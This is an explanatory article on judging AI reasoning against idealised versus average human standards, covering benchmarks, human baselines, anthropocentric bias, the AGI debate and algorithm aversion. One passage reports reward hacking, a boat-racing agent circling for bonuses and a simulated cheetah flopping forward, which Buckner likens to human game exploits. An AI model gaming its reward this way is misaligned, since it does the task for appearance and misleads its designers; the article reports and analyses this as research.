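# Idealised and average human standards in judging AI reasoning

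## What it means to compare an AI system with people

The idealised standard and the average human standard are two ways to judge how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons. The idealised standard requires a system to reason without error, or as well as an imagined expert who never makes mistakes. The average standard requires it to do about as well as ordinary people do when tested. The two standards are far apart because ordinary people get many reasoning problems wrong, so the same system can look poor by the idealised standard and fairly good by the average one.

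### Models, benchmarks and baselines

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through a network of connections, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections when the network gets something wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer can check. Many recent models, which developers call reasoning systems, also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers don't program the rules of logic into these models, so researchers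 have to test them to find out what they can do, much as they would with a person.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way of scoring them, which lets researchers compare one AI system with another. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks, and those people are the comparison group. Researchers measure baselines in several ways, some much better than others.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a typical early comparison. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2019, scored each system by its average across the tasks. The human baseline was 89.8, and Microsoft's model DeBERTa reached 90.3. The Index warned against concluding that a machine had overtaken people at reading, because a model can have the higher average and still do worse than people on some of the tasks. The baseline figure also doesn't show who the people were or how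 much they differed from one another.

### Four meanings of "human level"

The phrase "human level" can refer to at least four standards. The strictest is the norm, the rule of logic, probability or grammar that determines which answer is correct. A system meets it only by getting every answer right. People often use the norm as a human standard, though it hardly is one. The next strictest standard is the best expert, such as the strongest living mathematician or diagnostician. The third is the qualified professional, who has the training, does the work for a living and sometimes performs below their usual level. The last is the typical person, an adult whose performance on the task is near the middle of the general population.

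Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks, differ in which of these standards they use. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers only to "human performance", without specifying whose. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at "a well-educated adult". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, complained that a popular definition left the question "which people?" unanswered, and proposed a series of levels. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. From "Competent" upwards, they count only adults who have the skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent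 in English.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also from DeepMind, chose a wider group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (about equal to an American high-school diploma). They wanted to cover the full range of human ability among people with the schooling that many real tasks require. They would rank a system by the percentage of this sample that it outscores.

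A benchmark's official answers can be an unreliable standard. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on matters such as irony, moral permissibility and what other people believe, and collected judgements from 117 participants. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about recognising supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One item in that task, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was officially labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated it, on average, 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. It is more likely that the label is wrong, or that the question has no single answer, than that people can't recognise support. In either case, a model with a perfect score has only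 matched whoever wrote the labels. Logic and arithmetic are different because a proof or a calculation settles the answer, however few people find it.

### One score, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose the norm on a reasoning test is to make no errors, which earns the full 100 points. A large sample of the general adult population averages 60, with a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 15. People who do this sort of reasoning for a living average 85. A language model scores 75.

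The model's score of 75 leads to three different verdicts, depending on the standard, and each is calculated correctly. The model fails by the norm because it lost a quarter of the points. It scored ten points below the professionals. It also scored (75 − 60) / 15 = 1 standard deviation above the average for adults in general, which is higher than about 84% of adults if the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

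The same calculation can be applied to the standards themselves. The professional average is 25 points, or 1.67 standard deviations, above the general average, and about 5% of adults would reach it. An error-free paper is 2.67 standard deviations above the general average, a score that fewer than one adult in 250 would reach according to the curve. Somebody who marks the model down for not being perfect is therefore applying a standard that nearly everyone in the sample, and presumably most of the professionals, would fail to meet.

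The spread of human scores matters as much as the average. If adults average 60 on a test and their scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores 75 would beat 99.9% of them when the standard deviation is 5, but about 77% when it is 20. Real scores seldom follow the curve exactly, especially on easy tests where many people get full marks, so it is safer to count how many people the system outscored.

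The two DeepMind schemes would rate this model quite differently. If the professionals count as the skilled adults, and their average is also their median, Morris and colleagues would have to rate the model "Emerging", the lowest of their AI levels. Burnell and colleagues' method would place it near the 84th percentile, perhaps a little lower because their sample leaves out adults with less schooling. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

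### Having an ability

People may compare an AI system with humans to find out whether it has some ability, whether it is like us, or whether to use it in place of someone. Each purpose requires its own comparison group.

Ability is the hardest to infer from a score. A score records performance, which is what a person or a system did on one occasion, under that occasion's limits. The underlying ability is called competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows that the past tense is "swam" but slipped through inattention, and nobody infers that they don't know English. By contrast, someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence of Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

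In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance and competence without using the word "know", because whether a machine can know anything is disputed. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour fits the norm for a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that norm under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics performs badly despite having it. They argue that researchers who study language models take account of the first possibility but tend to overlook the second.

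They illustrate this with an experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on whether models are sensitive to grammar. One method was to ask the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better English sentence. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. Judging grammar is an extra demand on top of following it, for fluent human speakers as well.

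An admirer of a system could explain away any failure by appealing to a hidden competence. Firestone's remedy is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. For example, chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps they only lack the right vocal tract. So researchers had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, raised among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which made a missing competence the more likely explanation.

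The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. One is reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily. The other is dismissing a capacity because it works in an unfamiliar way or because the model misses a standard that people would also miss. To avoid holding a model to a standard that people miss, it is sensible to compare it with people who everyone already agrees have the ability, usually typical adults. If adults who average 60 on the invented test can reason, a score of 75 can't by itself show that the model can't.

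A good test score doesn't show that a model has the ability being tested, since the questions may have been in its training text. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a model that has memorised a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general procedure for addition. Only the second model can add, even if its procedure looks nothing like a person's. They also consider the objection that human thought should be the yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking in language and models learn from human text. They reply that human abilities are a fine place to start looking, but a system needn't share every feature of them to qualify.

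### Being like people

A system can be as good as people without resembling them. Ying and colleagues use "human-level" for matching people's accuracy and "human-like" for making similar mistakes, showing similar uncertainty and producing a similar spread of answers across a population. The model with 75 points might miss questions that almost everyone gets right and solve ones that most people get wrong, which would put it above the human average without making it very human-like. A perfect score would make it even less human-like. That is a problem for a researcher who wants to simulate how people will respond to a new product, but not for proving theorems, where, as Ying and colleagues point out, copying human errors may even be counterproductive.

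Comparing an AI system with people requires a specific population and the full range of its answers. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) urges researchers to specify which population they are using. Psychologists have relied too heavily on educated participants from rich, industrialised democracies, and similar people wrote a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. A model may therefore resemble this group without resembling other people.

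It is also unclear whether an AI system must resemble people in more than its behaviour. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) examine the dispute over whether models have theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. They attribute much of it to researchers not making clear whether a model should match human behaviour or the computations that produce it, a choice that even a careful human baseline cannot settle.

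### Taking someone's place

Anyone deciding whether to use an AI system for a job needs to know who would otherwise do it. Often that is a qualified professional, sometimes an ordinary employee, and sometimes nobody. In the invented example, a firm that employs professionals would lose ten points on average by switching to the model. That the model outscores 84% of adults doesn't matter to this firm, which would not have hired most of them. A person who can't afford a professional may instead be choosing between the model and no help at all.

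A test score isn't enough to compare an AI system with people, even with the right comparison group. Burnell and colleagues insist that their cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the actual work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests but worse in practice.

Jason Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, noticed that people tend to switch standards when they discuss whether AI should replace or assist human decision-makers. Benchmarking exercises use measured human performance, but in these discussions people often compare AI with an ideal human, such as a first-rate physician with an excellent bedside manner, rather than with the mixed range of physicians who actually practise.

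Collins's example is a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues. They took 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer questions from the public, and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers to be of good or very good quality, compared with 22% of the physicians', and the figures for empathy were 45% and 5%. Collins then downloaded the answers and found that the physicians' averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. One physician replied to a person worried about cancer, "Why do you think you have pancreatic cancer?"

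This is weak evidence about doctors in a clinic. The physicians were typing short replies to strangers, the raters scored the text rather than patient outcomes, and the length of the chatbot's replies may have raised its scores. But for someone whose only other source of advice that evening is the forum, the physicians on it are the right comparison group.

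## How scholars come to judge machines against an inflated picture of people

Scholars who ask whether machines think as people do may be comparing the machine with a person who doesn't exist, as others do when they compare it with an ideal physician who has an excellent bedside manner. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this anthropofabulation, which means scoring non-human performance against an inflated picture of human ability.

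### A lesson from animal psychology

Buckner takes the idea from comparative psychology, which studies animal minds alongside our own. For much of the past century, researchers worried mainly about anthropomorphism, or reading human thoughts into animals that might be doing something simpler. They developed rules against it, such as Morgan's canon, under which they shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. More recently they recognised the opposite error, anthropocentrism, in which researchers miss an ability because it doesn't take the human form. For example, they might assume that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map, when bats and dolphins may build theirs by echolocation.

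In Buckner's view, tying an ability to its human form isn't always a mistake, because a few abilities may be unique to people. He thinks language with a recursive grammar, in which phrases nest inside other phrases, is probably one of them. Anthropofabulation is always a mistake because it adds a false belief about people. A great deal of psychological research casts doubt on the ideas, drawn from introspection and cultural tradition, that we reason dispassionately, have direct access to our own motives and don't depend much on our surroundings.

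The false belief affected experiments. In some comparisons of children with chimpanzees, the child sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while the chimpanzee faced strangers through Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked such differences because they assumed that human performance couldn't depend on such comforts. Comparative psychologists now generally regard these mismatches as errors. Buckner complains that researchers comparing AI with humans have examined the machines' behaviour closely but have seldom been as sceptical about the human behaviour.

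### Four criticisms of neural networks

Buckner applies the idea to four common criticisms of deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind most modern AI. Critics offer each one as evidence that the networks work quite differently from human minds. Buckner was writing mainly about networks that classify images or play games, and deliberately left language out. Of his four replies, the one about opacity is the strongest and the one about adversarial images is the weakest.

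One criticism is that the networks need too much data. Researchers usually train image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million games against versions of itself. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life. People can apparently learn to draw an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once.

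Buckner replies that common-sense estimates of how many examples people learn from are too low. People stop seeing motion as continuous below about ten to twelve images a second. At that rate, an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and recordings from rats suggest that it makes up new ones, such as maze routes the animal has never run. Buckner therefore thinks it fair to count the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples. An adult who learns a new written character at a glance has also had years of practice with other characters.

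This shows that a count of one is wrong, but it doesn't establish the right count, and Buckner admits that it is hard to decide how to score human learning. Successive views of a toy are nearly identical, so 7,000 of them presumably teach much less than 7,000 different photographs. AlphaGo played at least 2,000 times as many games of Go as Lee, who would have had to replay every game of his life in his head some 2,000 times to catch up. Research on language, which Buckner left out, gives his side some support. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews evidence that models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from about as much language as a child might plausibly encounter. That evidence is about syntax, though, and chatbots learn a great deal else from their vast training texts.

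The criticism about adversarial examples concerns images designed to fool a network. In a well-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the network labelled the picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Networks also confidently classify "rubbish images", which look meaningless to people, as objects. Critics suspect that such a network never learned what a panda is and only picked up tricks that work on ordinary photographs.

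Buckner relies here on two sets of experiments. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people rubbish images with a list of possible labels, and people could predict with high accuracy which label a network had chosen. The network also had to pick from a list, which had no option for a picture that looked like nothing in particular. A person can say an inkblot looks like a duck without believing it is one, but nobody had trained the network to make that distinction. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on adversarial examples did well on new, ordinary images. When the researchers removed the features that make a network vulnerable to such examples, its performance on ordinary images fell. These features therefore seem to be real regularities that people can't see or don't use.

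These experiments make it hard to call the networks frauds. But the one on rubbish images doesn't help defend the network's answer on the panda, which people still see as a panda. If networks depend on regularities that people don't use, that supports the critics' broader claim that networks see differently from us. And "gibbon" is still the wrong answer for anyone who wants to know which animal is in the photograph. Buckner also mentions an altered picture of a cat that people often take for a dog, but he calls this line of evidence controversial.

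Critics also call the networks black boxes, because nobody can look at their billions of numbers and tell why they made a decision. Buckner replies that people are black boxes too, even to themselves. He argues that we confuse explaining what caused a decision with justifying it, because we assume that people who give their reasons are reporting the causes.

Research on split-brain patients suggests that people can give plausible reasons for their actions without knowing the real ones. Surgeons sometimes cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to reduce seizures. Experimenters can then show only the right half an instruction to get up and walk. When the patient gets up and is asked why, the left half, which handles most language and never saw the instruction, offers a plausible reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen. People with intact brains do much the same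 in experiments on "choice blindness". The experimenter asks them to choose something, distracts them and then hands them an option they didn't pick. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch.

People even seem to prefer such explanations. Upol Ehsan and colleagues built a system that played the video game *Frogger* and justified its moves with reasons collected from human players. Participants found these reasons more satisfying than more accurate accounts of what caused the moves.

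The reply about opacity works well because it uses experiments on people. A critic who said that a mind must understand its own reasons for acting would have to exclude most of us. The experiments don't show that people never know why they acted, and Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of AI than of people. But that demand would concern how we use AI, which is separate from whether it resembles us.

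The last criticism concerns reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what the designer wanted to encourage. OpenAI trained a network on a boat-racing game, with the score as its reward. The network learned to steer in tight circles, collecting bonus items that kept reappearing, and never finished the race. In another simulation, a network rewarded for moving a cheetah forward learned to make it fall over and flop along on its back. Critics conclude that such systems don't understand the problem.

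Buckner compares AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards with human players of *Fallout 4*, who found they could earn a little experience by building a copper statue and taking it apart again. One exploit involved doing this for twelve hours, until tens of thousands of statues filled a town. We blame the game's design rather than concluding that such players have misunderstood the game, and its programmers change the rewards. Universities that chase rankings and researchers who chase citation scores often behave no better.

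This is a good answer to anyone who infers a lack of understanding from the behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the network understood as much as the players did. The players presumably knew how to play *Fallout 4* properly and could have gone back to doing so, whereas the boat network had only the score to guide it and may have had no concept of a race.

### Whose mistakes count

Critics sometimes excuse in people what they hold against machines. A native speaker who says "swimmed" has made a slip, but when a language model makes an equally elementary mistake, critics may conclude that it never had the ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers adopt this double standard out of a respectable wish to resist anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism may well be the more irresponsible error, but the opposite bias doesn't correct it.

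There may also be a simpler cause. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, suggest that people are less likely to notice the fallacies and illusions they are prone to themselves, or don't think them significant. A model's mistakes stand out when they are ones we would never make. For consistency, Hussain and colleagues ask anyone who thinks a silly error discredits a model's thinking to explain why our own silly errors don't discredit ours.

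Part of the explanation is that we know much more about people than about language models. The speaker who said "swimmed" has produced thousands of correct sentences, and every other fluent speaker we have met has had much the same competence. Millière and Rathkopf accept that tests designed for people rest on such background assumptions, which may not hold for language models. A single error is therefore weaker evidence against a person than against an unfamiliar model. But that would justify testing the model further, not immediately concluding that it lacks the ability.

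Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds. In one, which they call auxiliary oversight, researchers assume that failing a test always shows a missing competence, and overlook obstacles unrelated to that competence. For example, a student may fail to do a sum in their head but solve it at once with pen and paper, and a bilingual child may miss a word because their other language interferes. Millière and Rathkopf describe three sorts of obstacle for language models.

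A model can fail a test because the task makes demands beyond the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person at puzzles with strings of letters. If ABC becomes ABE, for instance, then MNO should become MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. They took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do unreliably unless they can run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they do it. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap between people and models.

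Limited computation can also hide a model's ability. Many models do better when they write out intermediate steps, so a model that gives a wrong answer at once may be able to solve the problem with more computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces any words. One test item described someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the answer after only a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

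The remaining obstacle is that memorised answers can interfere with a general procedure in the same network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general procedure, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new sums until a later stage of training removed those answers.

Mechanistic chauvinism is their name for the other kind of anthropocentric bias, in which researchers dismiss a model's success because it works differently from people, even though it does as well or better. Anthropofabulation exaggerates how well people do, whereas mechanistic chauvinism treats the human way of doing something as the only way that counts. For example, earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans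 and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that a system might manage without them, so feedback may be sufficient for these tasks without being necessary.

All this gives a model's defenders many excuses for its failures. Researchers can check some of them by following Firestone's suggestion to remove the obstacle and test again. In the letter puzzles, that would mean letting the model run code. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the network, though they warn that a mechanism that looks promising may contribute little to what the network does. Even then, people may still disagree about which ability matters. Buckner notes that this can look like a disagreement about evidence, but no experiment will settle it until both sides agree on what they are testing.

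### The claim that AI already matches human intelligence

In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego drew a much bolder conclusion than Buckner's. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then reject requirements that they consider unfair.

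According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism. It also doesn't require mastery of everything, a mind built like ours, or superhuman abilities. Chen, the lead author, told her that many people imagine an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, but "no individual human can do that". Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, don't disqualify a model either, because people have false memories and cognitive biases.

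This is a sound argument against requiring perfection. If individual people have general intelligence, and all of them make mistakes and are hopeless at something, then neither failing can rule out general intelligence.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes an argument that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge whether people do. We infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. The argument's proponents sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation at the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in writing. In one such test, GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time, more often than the humans did. The next tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level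 problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was more than we ask of one another.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that defining intelligence by cognitive tasks is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence. He also considers the definition too broad because it can't separate intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't dug up pyrite. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He argues that computers process symbols without grasping what they mean, so they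 can only simulate intelligence, as a stage magician can only simulate magic however good the trick.

Buckner distrusts words such as "genuine" and "real" in these debates because critics can redefine them whenever a machine meets the old definition. Feser does state what he means by genuine intelligence. His argument also doesn't need an inflated picture of human performance, because he holds that even a machine that never made a mistake would only be simulating intelligence. So pointing out that people make mistakes too doesn't answer him. But he isn't entirely free of the double standard. When programs mistake the meaning of a word, he takes this as evidence that they don't understand, but when they stop making such mistakes, he counts the improvement as a more convincing simulation rather than as evidence of understanding.

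Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, made a narrower objection in the comments on Daily Nous. If a look-up table were large enough, it could give a good answer to anything typed into it, but nobody would call it intelligent. The same answers can therefore come from an intelligent system or an unintelligent one, so their source matters. Knowing that a person answered without help from a phone gives us evidence about how they did it, and using that evidence isn't a bias. The objection weakens the claim that fairness means judging people and machines by behaviour alone.

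However, it doesn't show that language models are like the table, and Nanda's network is one example of a system that moved from memorising answers to using a general procedure.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He objects to treating people and models as two comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. To establish that a system is intelligent, he would want evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

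It is strange to deny that a system is intelligent because we understand how it works. A complete neuroscience would presumably explain everything people do, and we wouldn't then stop calling them intelligent. Hussain and colleagues also point out that a simple training objective needn't produce a simple system. They joke that evolution made humans "just next-child producers". We can know that developers trained a model to predict text without knowing which procedures it learned to do this well.

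The most empirical reply came from the computer scientist Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Capraro and the cognitive scientist Marcus. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that matching outputs don't show matching capacities. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do it with new photographs too, but nobody supposes that the birds could reason flexibly about people. They also cite a study in which language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two groups often agreed on the final rating. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, the people frequently lost confidence or withheld judgement, whereas the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material they were given flagged the uncertainty.

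This is better evidence of a difference than a list of silly mistakes, because it compares people and models on the same task. The reasons the evaluators gave call for some caution, since people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they hadn't made. But the evaluators did withhold judgement, and that evidence doesn't depend on their own explanations. The study dates from 2025, and newer models may handle uncertainty better.

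Other readers thought the *Nature* article shifted its own standard. Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls requiring a body an anthropocentric bias, although moving about in the world is something humans can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to a switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", as if the two terms meant the same thing.

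### Error rates and rules

Even if mistakes don't rule out reasoning, a system that makes as many mistakes as people do may not reason the way they do. Buckner is careful to say that he isn't trying to establish that neural networks are intelligent.

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 sums right. The person loses track in the longest sums and improves with pencil and paper. The model gets long sums right when the numbers are common in its training text, and short ones wrong when they aren't. Their error rates are identical, but the person has a general procedure for addition and a limited memory, while the model probably has no general procedure. It may be relying on what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that approximate retrieval doesn't require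 a model to have seen a question before, because it can piece the answer together from similar material.

The norm may be the right standard for judging whether a system has mastered a rule. If most adults got a long multiplication wrong, matching their performance wouldn't show that a model had mastered multiplication. Millière and Rathkopf's own definition of competence also depends on the norm. Human results are still useful because they suggest which mistakes are compatible with knowing the rule. People who know how to multiply tend to make more mistakes as the numbers get longer, and can usually find a mistake when told there is one.

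Sceptics about language models ask for human data too. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the language abilities of humans vs large language models*, describe a "human-like paradox", in which researchers call a model's abilities human-like without comparing it with any humans. Leivada and colleagues want measurements of people to challenge claims that machines are like us, whereas Buckner wants them to challenge claims that machines are unlike us.

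Leivada and colleagues also reject Hu and Frank's grammar test, which compares the probabilities of paired sentences. People can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, so Leivada and colleagues looked for a probability cut-off that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Across 13 models, the best cut-off sorted only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly. This is a harsh test, since a sentence can also be improbable because it is long or contains rare words, and researchers use matched pairs to cancel out such effects. The pairs remain reasonable evidence that a model is sensitive to grammar, but they are poor evidence that it is human-like, because no person has taken the same test and researchers cannot read the probability of a sentence directly from a person's brain.

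## Why users expect machines to be nearly perfect

Ordinary users often hold AI systems to an idealised standard too. Psychologists have proposed several reasons. Users may expect at first that machines will hardly ever fail, give up on a machine sooner than on a person, misjudge what a mistake reveals, or think too highly of human judgement. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and some evidence suggests that people trust chatbots too much.

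### The perfect automation schema

A schema is a set of expectations that someone brings to a new situation. People who hold the perfect automation schema expect machines to work almost perfectly and are unforgiving when they don't.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire with two scales. One measures high expectations, and the other measures all-or-none thinking, roughly the belief that a machine either works or is useless. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted the aids. All-or-none thinking was associated with a loss of trust after the mistakes, but high expectations were not. The two scales were only weakly correlated, and Merritt and colleagues suggested treating them as measures of separate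 things.

People can apparently expect a great deal of a machine and still tolerate its mistakes. This does not fit easily with the simple explanation that people turn against machines because they expected too much of them.

The questionnaire also had a weakness, which was that people's answers to items on the same scale didn't agree very well. In 2022 Gibson, Capiola and colleagues published a more reliable version. It was about as good as the old one at predicting whether people found a system trustworthy, intended to rely on it or endorsed its use.

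Both questionnaires measure how people differ from one another. They can show that all-or-none thinkers lose more trust than other people, but not that most of us are all-or-none thinkers, or that we are stricter with machines than with people. To test whether we are stricter with machines, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only whether it seems to come from a person or a machine.

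In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger and colleagues had participants work on a simulated medical X-ray task with help from an adviser described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The adviser was flawless at first, then made mistakes, then was flawless again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and they were no less forgiving of the AI than of the people. These results supported neither part of the schema, which holds that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and forgive their errors less readily than human ones. The choice of comparison group also matters, because the researchers would have found that people trust AI more than humans if they had included only the novice, and less if they had included only the expert.

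### Losing confidence after a mistake

The best-known evidence that people forgive machines less than people is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The term means preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs better. The study used simple statistical models, which are very different from chatbots.

In the largest of the five studies, 1,036 people recruited online predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They and a statistical model used the same few facts about each state, such as its population rank and its number of major airports. Some participants first made ten practice predictions and learned how far off they were. Others saw ten of the model's predictions, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own next prediction or the model's would determine a bonus of up to a dollar.

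The model was the better choice because its predictions were wrong by 4.3 places on average, while the participants' were wrong by 8.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of the data, reports how many participants in each group chose the model.

| What participants saw first | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Only their own predictions | 157 of 261 | 60% |
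| Only the model's predictions | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Across the combined groups in *Reproducing the original findings*, 57% of the people who hadn't seen the model at work chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, made no detectable difference to what people chose. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants predicted how well business students had done. They also found it when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts instead of their own, so pride can't be the whole explanation.

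Some loss of confidence was reasonable. People who had seen no predictions thought the model would get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got 6.0. Those who had watched it work estimated about 15, which was still far too high. But people who saw both their own predictions and the model's expected the model to get 15.8 states exactly right and themselves 8.6, and most still bet on themselves. A belief that people were more likely to be perfect therefore can't explain why they rejected the model.

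Participants may have expected people to improve. In four of the studies, they rated the human forecaster as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, it would be sensible to hold a mistake against the model for longer. But there was little sign of improvement in the forecasts. In the one study where everyone got feedback on 15 practice forecasts, their average error was 29.1 percentiles during practice and 28.6 afterwards.

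In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out that this work does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although later writers often cited it as if it did. Participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to choose it. In Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments, people often preferred an algorithm's advice. In one of them, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read some advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off the true weight, but half the participants were told it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of other people's guesses and averaging is a very simple algorithm.

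Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Participants gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.45 and other people's advice 0.30. Somebody who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's. Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers in the field who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite.

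These findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. People lean towards an algorithm before they see it fail, and away from it afterwards. The human advisers in the weight experiment were also ordinary participants, more like the novice in the X-ray task than the expert. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

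Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people are simply hard on whatever is new. Their participants read about a college that tested either a human admissions officer or an algorithm on picking out 30 students who had failed to graduate. In both cases, 16 of the 30 were missed. Some participants also read that human officers had done the job for ten years, that 85% of the industry used them and that the system depended on them. Others read the same about algorithms.

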